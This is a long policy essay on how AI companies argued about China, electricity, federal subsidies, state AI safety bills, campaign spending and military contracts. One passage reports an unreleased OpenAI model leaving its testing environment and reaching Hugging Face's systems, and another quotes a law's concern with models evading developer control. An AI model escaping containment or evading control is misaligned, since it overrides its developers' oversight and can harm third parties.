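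Wind and solar, which are intermittent, made up 83% of the 429 GW China added, while coal and gas added 54 GW, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Official Chinese data in Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) show that the country's plants ran for the equivalent of 1,392 hours at full capacity in the first half of 2026, or 32% of the 4,344 hours in that period. At that rate, the 429 GW would deliver 137 GW on average. This is an upper limit, because coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants raise the 32% figure, and the new capacity was mostly wind and solar.

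*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. That puts the American total at about 4.4 trillion, which is about 40% of what the 1,251 GW of American capacity that OpenAI counted would produce if it ran at full output all year.

| | China | United States |
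|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW |
| Average use of all plants | 32% | 40% |
| Average output of the addition at that rate | 137 GW at most | About 20 GW |
| Capacity of all data centers, 2026 | Over 24 GW | 56 GW |

The gap shrinks from about eight to one to less than seven to one, but it is still very large. China could also spare the power. Its peak demand reached a record 1,551 GW in July 2026, when it had over 2,000 GW of capacity that didn't depend on wind or sun. Some of those plants would have been under repair or not in the provinces that needed the power, but the margin is wide. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the 137 GW.

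Most of China's new power goes to uses other than AI, however. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's total consumption. Factories and homes need electricity whatever happens in AI. The last row of the table comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) and covers all data centers, including many with no AI chips. Even so, the United States has more than twice China's data center capacity, with less than half the electricity.

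### Chips are the tighter limit in China

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running at the data center that Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, had built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Together they had about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which shows how much power the computers inside can use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably in the buildings.

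That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Musk, whose SpaceX owns Colossus 2, has nevertheless predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because it has more electricity.

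Horinger uses very little electricity by Chinese standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power for its computers at 0.17 gigawatts (GW). Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C, the main chip at the site, by the end of March 2026, and about 11% of them had gone to Horinger. All the 910Cs sold would therefore fill about nine such sites and use roughly 1.5 GW. China adds that much average output every few days. Huawei had also sold 600,000 of its weaker 910B chips, but including them would not change this comparison much.

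One site may not represent the whole country, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some of them in data centers abroad. But the national figures support the same conclusion. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at roughly 4% of Nvidia's, in line with the figure Anthropic had cited.

OpenAI's comparison would matter much more if China could buy the chips it lacks. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. China already has the electricity to run them. The electron gap is therefore at least as good an argument for export controls as for subsidizing American power plants. OpenAI had already asked in March to keep China out of the chip market. Its October position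 was consistent with that request but emphasized electricity.

### Whether the United States is short of power

American companies do have trouble getting electricity. Nadella said in late 2025 that it was more accurate to say Microsoft was short of power than short of chips, according to ruima's *AI's bottleneck is power* (2025). *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing more than anything else does.

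But much of the trouble lies in connecting data centers to the grid. OpenAI's 2024 blueprint counted about 700 GW of solar, 400 GW of storage and 200 GW of wind waiting for connections. Developers will never build some of those projects, but the United States has plenty of people who want to build power plants. It built only 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, by Anthropic's count, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* likewise treats delivering power as a more basic problem than choosing a fuel.

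Data centers may not have to wait for new power plants or lines. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University report that found room for about 100 GW of data centers on existing American grids, provided they cut their use when demand peaks. OpenAI said its own data centers could do this. Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

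None of this has much to do with China, since a data center in Texas would wait just as long for its grid connection if China added 40 GW of capacity instead of 429. But the comparison gave the companies an argument for the government to move quickly and share the cost, when an ordinary industrial customer would have been told to wait. It also made the American position look worse than it was. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and American projects moved faster than those in most other countries.

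### The dispute over a federal "backstop"

The companies stood to gain from the help they requested, and this publicly embarrassed OpenAI in November 2025. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for the company's building plans, which would cost more than $1 trillion. She said federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). With a guarantee, lenders charge less because taxpayers repay them if the borrower cannot.

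David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware (2025) reported. He added that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place, according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. This answered the national-security case well, because America's lead in AI did not depend on OpenAI's survival. Friar said within hours that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quoted Altman as writing, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." The next day officials told Bloomberg that the idea was not under consideration.

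Altman's denial was narrower than it sounded. In September OpenAI had supported federal loan guarantees for AI companies that buy American-made chips, which are a large part of what goes into a data center. The guarantees were meant partly to reduce "financing costs for AI companies procuring high-cost chips". The October letter asked for a tax credit that would cover data centers themselves. The 2024 blueprint had used "government backstops" as a heading, though in reference to energy projects. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee raised the suspicion that OpenAI was pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government". In January 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed the requests and objected to "privatizing profits and socializing losses" (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

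A request can be self-interested and still be justified. Loans to transformer manufacturers would help everyone who uses the grid, since key parts can take more than two years to arrive. The tax credit for data centers is harder to defend. OpenAI said in the same letter that Stargate was on course to secure its full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule, so the project does not seem to need public money.

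### Household bills and the votes of November 2026

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. Utilities may spread the cost of new lines and substations over all their customers, and higher demand can push up the market price of power. Fortune reported that data centers added at least $15 a month to a typical Ohio household's bill in the summer of 2025.

OpenAI argued that more capacity would make power cheaper for everyone, and that data centers able to cut their use at peak times would reduce the need for expensive grid upgrades. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover the price increases that its data centers caused, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic commits to 100% funding for AI-driven grid upgrades* (2026). The promise is a real concession, but it is voluntary and covers only one company. The cost of a new substation is fairly easy to assign to the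 customer who needed it, but when several companies are building at once, it is much harder to determine how much each one raised the market price of power.

Many voters were not persuaded. On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). The measures paused, limited or banned construction, mostly in small or rural places. Gearino (2026), in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, calls Ohio the center of the movement. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. The 40 wins probably overstate national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot where people are already angry. But Democrats who campaigned on reining in data centers also did well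 in races for Congress and governor, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026).

Some commentators used the argument about a race with China against voters who rejected data centers. Eastman (2026) wrote in *Voters Pull the Plug on Big Tech’s AI Data Center Boom* that China "may have been the biggest winner" of the day. American companies will build more slowly if enough towns refuse, but a single refusal mostly sends the project to another town. China's chip shortage also leaves more time to debate sites than this argument assumes.

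Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have taken some of these decisions away from local voters. The company said one advantage of federal land was that developers would not need state or local zoning approval. It suggested sites that affect few people, mostly in the West, so the plan would not have forced a data center on an Ohio suburb, but the company still treated local consent mainly as a source of delay.

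### Where safety went

OpenAI's 2024 blueprint, the Stargate announcement, and the executive summary of *Build AI in America* do not mention any danger from AI itself. OpenAI discussed safety testing in its October letter, but only to renew its March offer of voluntary cooperation.

The omission of extinction risk from both companies' energy plans matters because public help gives the government a chance to ask for something in return. A plan for power lines does not have to cover the subject, however, and both companies wrote about catastrophic risks elsewhere. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, discussed what the public should expect from such support in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (2025). Safety tests would be one reasonable condition for a 5 GW training site, since the site is meant to produce a more capable model than any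 yet tested.

Warning about AI's dangers can also make power plants harder to build. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, the former congressman Brad Carson notes that large majorities of Americans distrust AI and want heavy regulation. He argues that they might accept a nearby nuclear plant to light their homes, but AI companies now want the plant for a technology that the companies themselves say will take people's jobs. An executive who needs a town's approval for a data center therefore has a reason to talk about China instead.

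## National security and the state patchwork as arguments against state AI bills

Congress left most regulation of AI models to the states, and as of August 2026 the country had no federal AI safety statute, as Alex Goryachev (2026) noted. Companies that opposed state bills relied on two arguments. The first is that dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks are matters of national security and so belong to the federal government. The second, the patchwork argument, is that differing state AI laws would burden developers and weaken the country. Both are arguments for preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. Anthropic accepted much of both arguments but still supported several of the bills.

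### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

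The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required a yearly outside audit. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, the state attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training ($10 million for a $100 million model), and up to 30% for a repeat violation. Even so, the bill was milder than what Altman had asked the US Senate for in May 2023, because it did not require a license that an agency could refuse or revoke.

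OpenAI (2024) nevertheless opposed it. On August 21, 2024, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that weapons risks were "best managed by the federal government", which had the expert agencies. He argued that states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thinly. Kwon also wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws", and said a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". He cited Altman's Washington Post op-ed, published less than a month earlier.

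Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision" of the bill, in his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board, but not to any of the duties the bill placed on developers. Wiener also had the support of Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, so people with careers in national security evidently did not all think California should stay out of AI regulation.

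Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed as the bill changed. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill "in its current form". It objected mainly to letting the state sue before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked and officials might enforce the wrong ones. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans. Under its proposal, unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state could punish companies only for dishonesty or for failing to follow their plans. If a catastrophe happened, a court could consider the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer was liable.

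Legislators adopted many of these changes, and on August 21, the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic (2024) agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle risks related to national security. But it expected serious misuse of AI in perhaps one to three years, and feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". This timeline largely explains why the two companies reached opposite conclusions about the bill. Anthropic also had less to lose, since it already followed a plan like the one the bill required.

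Other opponents said more about the burden on AI companies. Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Meta's Rob Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties on companies that release their models openly. His objection about missing standards was serious and close to Anthropic's. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) warned of an "increasingly fragmenting AI regulatory framework". Musk, by contrast, cautiously supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

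Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, but his reasons differed from OpenAI's. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in the national-security side of AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Senator Wiener's office said the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

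### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, opponents of state AI rules turned to Congress. Republicans added a provision to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate version tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

The trade group Incompas lobbied for the moratorium on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its head, Chip Pickering, called the moratorium the right policy for American leadership and "equally important in the race against China", AppleInsider reported, citing the Financial Times. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for a narrower measure that would give companies relief from state laws on frontier model security if they cooperated with the federal government.

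Amodei criticized the moratorium in a New York Times article that June. He called the motives behind it "understandable", citing the patchwork of inconsistent laws and the fear of falling behind China, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. But he argued that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" when AI might change the world within two years. He proposed a federal standard that would make developers publish their testing policies and their plans for reducing risk. He wanted state laws to follow the same model until Congress acted, after which the federal standard could supersede them. He therefore objected to overriding the states with "no national policy as a backstop", not to preemption itself.

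Ted Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the vote a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and White House officials, and said the ban had been the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta.

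The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted with the majority after his compromise failed. It is also weak evidence of senators' views on catastrophic risk. Blackburn worried about the ban's effect on laws that protect children online and consumers' privacy. Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, named robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also opposed the ban, Inside Privacy reported. The moratorium was so broad that it united opponents who cared about different state technology laws.

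### SB 53, RAISE and the December order

Wiener had meanwhile written a second bill, SB 53 (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), which dropped the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that have over $500 million in yearly revenue |
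| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow it |
| Release of a risky model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
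| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 resembles the law Anthropic described in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline, but lacks the liability after a catastrophe that Anthropic also wanted. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Howard Lutnick omitted loss of control from the list of tasks for the federal testing center.

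After its flat opposition the year before, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with other governments' frameworks. It made the request in a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). According to PYMNTS, a developer that had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI would count as complying with California's rules, and agreements with the federal testing center would also form part of a compliance route. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork drawn from 1,000 state bills and asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's industries "tangled in state-by-state regulations impeding transistor innovation".

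The letter weakens the post's argument. Lehane wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, OpenAI had voluntarily accepted most of the burden that it said could slow American innovation. He could fairly object to duplicate paperwork, but that is a much smaller problem than losing a contest like the Space Race. Three months earlier, Altman had told senators that European rules delayed OpenAI's products.

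Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8. It still preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". KQED described it as the first large AI company to support the bill. By then OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and the Republican-led Congress to block state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the law grew partly out of a report on frontier AI that Newsom had requested.

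On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that did some of what the Senate had refused to do by law. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state ones, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. In the order, he repeated the patchwork argument, complaining of 50 different regulatory regimes. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so California's stayed in force.

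New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June, and Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported RAISE and then a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, in early 2026. He also said such transparency laws were no longer enough and called for binding federal tests.

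### OpenAI returns to California in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had left its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 22, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which had focused on deployment, by requiring companies to monitor frontier models during training and testing. Goryachev reports that OpenAI presented the incident as evidence that policing itself had not been enough.

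On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813, which concerned independent assessments of AI risk, and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, calls this "reverse federalism" because OpenAI was using state laws as a model for the national rules it still wanted. Nair also suspects a scheme to protect established companies from competitors. That is possible, but Nair reports that the national rules OpenAI sought would exempt start-ups and open-weight models, the competitors such a scheme would need to burden.

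Two years earlier, Kwon had told California that the federal government should handle frontier safety. He had left the states to deal with subjects such as hiring bias and deepfakes, and to help build data centers and power plants. OpenAI still preferred a national rule, but it no longer claimed that states were the wrong place to start.

### Does the patchwork argument hold?

The argument is that state laws on frontier AI will differ, that meeting all of them will cost much more than meeting one national rule, and that the extra cost will slow American developers enough to help China. Its other premise is that a national rule will protect the public at least as well as state laws, so the country loses nothing by overriding the states.

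The large numbers of bills that companies quoted are weak evidence for the first step of the argument. The 1,000 bills OpenAI cited covered every kind of AI law, and legislatures pass only a small share of what their members propose. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force when the moratorium failed, and many dealt with subjects that Kwon had said states should handle. The laws that California and New York passed on catastrophic risk from frontier models were close copies. A developer can meet both states' incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can also use one safety plan for both states if the plan covers everything that either requires.

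This works because the laws mostly require disclosure. It would work less well if ten states each passed something like SB 1047, because courts in each state could disagree about which risks were unreasonable, and a developer cannot release a model in Nevada and reliably keep it out of California. The patchwork argument was therefore a better objection to SB 1047 than to SB 53, although SB 1047 was the only such bill in 2024. California's legislators also saw the problem, so SB 53 overrides new local rules on the same subject and lets a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard if the state approves it.

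SB 53 limits compliance costs by letting developers use the safety documents they already publish with new models, and its penalties are small for a company with $500 million in revenue. On competition with China, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese open models took the lead in 2025 anyway. This suggests that other factors mattered more, though it does not prove SB 1047 would have been harmless. Wiener recalled similar warnings that companies would leave California over its 2018 privacy law, and said this "did not happen".

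The last step in the argument is the weakest. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported in 2024. He described one as endorsing the US AI Safety Institute, one as widening access to research computing, and one as funding AI education. None would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it, as SB 1047 would have. In March 2025 the company offered the White House voluntary cooperation, and the moratorium's supporters proposed nothing to replace the state laws they wanted to stop. Anthropic was the exception, since Amodei proposed a federal standard in June 2025 that was about as strong as SB 53.

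A better argument for federal law, which the companies seldom made, is that people in a state like Ohio would live under rules written by California legislators they cannot vote out. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, so a strict law there would in practice govern models used across the country. That also makes a patchwork less likely. The voting argument is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but it gives little support for stopping California while Congress does nothing.

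### Whether the bills touched security work

SB 1047's safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract, and no part of the act applied where federal law preempted it. The bill also required the state's guidance to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, one of the agencies Kwon had said should be in charge.

Despite these protections, a company that supplied the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a lawsuit if its contract did not conflict with the state's rules. Anthropic had asked for the definition of critical harm to exclude military and intelligence operations, so that a developer would not be liable for "authorized government use of force", but the final text had no such exclusion. OpenAI could have asked for the same amendment, but did not do so in Kwon's letter.

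Amendments to SB 53 excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, and the law lets developers redact parts of their published documents to protect national security. With these provisions, it is hard to name any defense or intelligence work that the law would obstruct.

Kwon's argument about expertise was stronger. Some knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons is secret, and a state attorney general has no obvious way to judge whether a company tested for it properly. But both bills left the testing to developers, and neither stopped federal agencies from running tests too. In 2024 OpenAI treated national security as a reason for California to do less, while Shanahan and Weber, who had worked on these threats for the government, saw it as a reason to act.

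### Campaign money and the midterms

Companies also tried to influence who would write the next laws. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, including data centers and chip exports, but exclude election spending.

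In August 2025, investors and executives founded the campaign group Leading the Future to influence elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group raised about $125 million that year. It wanted one national AI policy and opposed candidates who favored strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta financed separate groups for state races.

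The main rival was Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards and was led by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI's president were now funding opposite sides of the argument the two companies began in their August 2024 letters.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They won so widely that a campaign group's record depends heavily on which candidates it happened to back. If the new Congress takes up AI, companies that have asked since 2024 for a federal law instead of state laws will have to say how strong a federal law they had in mind.

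## How AI companies justified military and intelligence work

OpenAI had already dropped its own ban on military use when it told California in August 2024 that weapons risks were a federal matter. Over the next year, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI also opened their models to American defense agencies or removed rules that restricted such use. The companies gave four kinds of reasons, none of which settles whether a model may choose targets or monitor a country's own citizens. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over those two uses in 2026, although Anthropic had argued as strongly as any company that democracies need military AI.

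### The rules that changed

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI | Usage policy stops listing "military and warfare" as a forbidden use | Some national-security uses "align with our mission" |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta | US defense agencies and their contractors may use Llama | To support "the safety, security and economic prosperity of America" |
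| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic | Palantir and Amazon offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies | To bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified work |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI | Partnership with the weapons maker Anduril against drones | The work "protects U.S. military personnel" |
| February 4, 2025 | Google | AI Principles lose their list of applications Google "will not pursue" | "Democracies should lead in AI development" |
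| June and July 2025 | OpenAI, then Anthropic, Google and xAI | Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each | The Pentagon wanted to keep a "strategic advantage over our adversaries" |

OpenAI replaced its long list of forbidden uses with broader rules, including one against using its service to "develop or use weapons". As an example of permitted work, it cited its project with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. Few people would object to that, or to a supply officer using ChatGPT, but the old wording had also ruled out helping a military planner decide what to bomb. Whether the new wording rules that out depends on how OpenAI interprets "use weapons".

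Meta's license for Llama, its openly released model, still banned "military, warfare" and espionage uses, but Meta made an exception for American national-security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Three days earlier, news had broken that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta could not take back weights it had already published, so the ban had mostly restricted customers who chose to follow it.

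Anthropic loosened its rules in stages. In June 2024 it wrote exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", while keeping its bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" throughout.

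Google gave up the most explicit promise. Since 2018 its principles had ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. In a blog post explaining the new version, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who had both signed the extinction statement, cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

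### Four reasons and two hard cases

Google and OpenAI relied mainly on the claim that democracies must lead in AI. That claim supports giving American commanders good software, including software that suggests targets, because Chinese commanders will have it too. It doesn't settle whether a person must approve each strike. It is also a reason against domestic surveillance. Altman argued in a 2024 op-ed that democracies should lead partly because authoritarian governments would use AI to spy on their own citizens, and a democracy that does the same weakens the case for its own lead.

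OpenAI and Anduril also described their work as defensive, because it was meant to protect American forces from drones. That restriction matters because drones have no crew. But air defense still involves selecting targets, and mistakes can kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American warplane, killing three airmen. The label "defensive" limits surveillance work even less, since governments nearly always describe surveillance as protection.

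Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to careless ones. For target selection, this argument holds if the careful company's model makes fewer mistakes, or if the company can refuse jobs the model does badly. The argument is weaker once the company has handed the model over. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and that its policy on military use was "a purely contractual limit". The argument also requires the company to be willing to refuse some contracts, because a company that would accept any contract to keep out a less careful rival would add little care of its own.

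Meta appealed to duty to the country. In June 2025 executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir went further by joining the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels. Meta did not say whether it meant a duty to do what an elected government lawfully asks or a duty to the Constitution, which American officers swear to defend. Under the first, a company should help with both targeting and surveillance wherever the law allows, but under the second it might refuse to help monitor citizens even where no statute forbids it.

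### What employees objected to

Google made its 2018 pledge in response to thousands of employees who objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google also let the Maven contract lapse. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military customers. Google replied that it followed its AI Principles. In February 2025, it removed the 2018 pledge from those principles.

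OpenAI employees questioned the Anduril deal on an internal forum, the Washington Post reported. One noted that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as an air defense system. Executives answered that the work was limited to defensive systems and would save American lives. Others on the forum supported the deal.

In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the parallel California case, 38 people from large AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" among those who best understood how AI could be misused.

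### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. There is no record of the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, complaining about either ban before late 2025. While the bans were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million award. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

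Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. An agency that promised to stay within the law could still use a model to combine these records into a profile of almost anyone.

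Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, did not want any supplier to have a say in operations. On January 9, 2026, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, in a memo with a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Two incidents hardened the Pentagon's position. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a ban. After the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, for Michael, the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic might shut Claude off. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

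The Pentagon's strongest complaint is that a commander might have to phone a company during a battle to ask for an exception. No commander could plan around that, and a clear ban would be better than an exception that might not come in time.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

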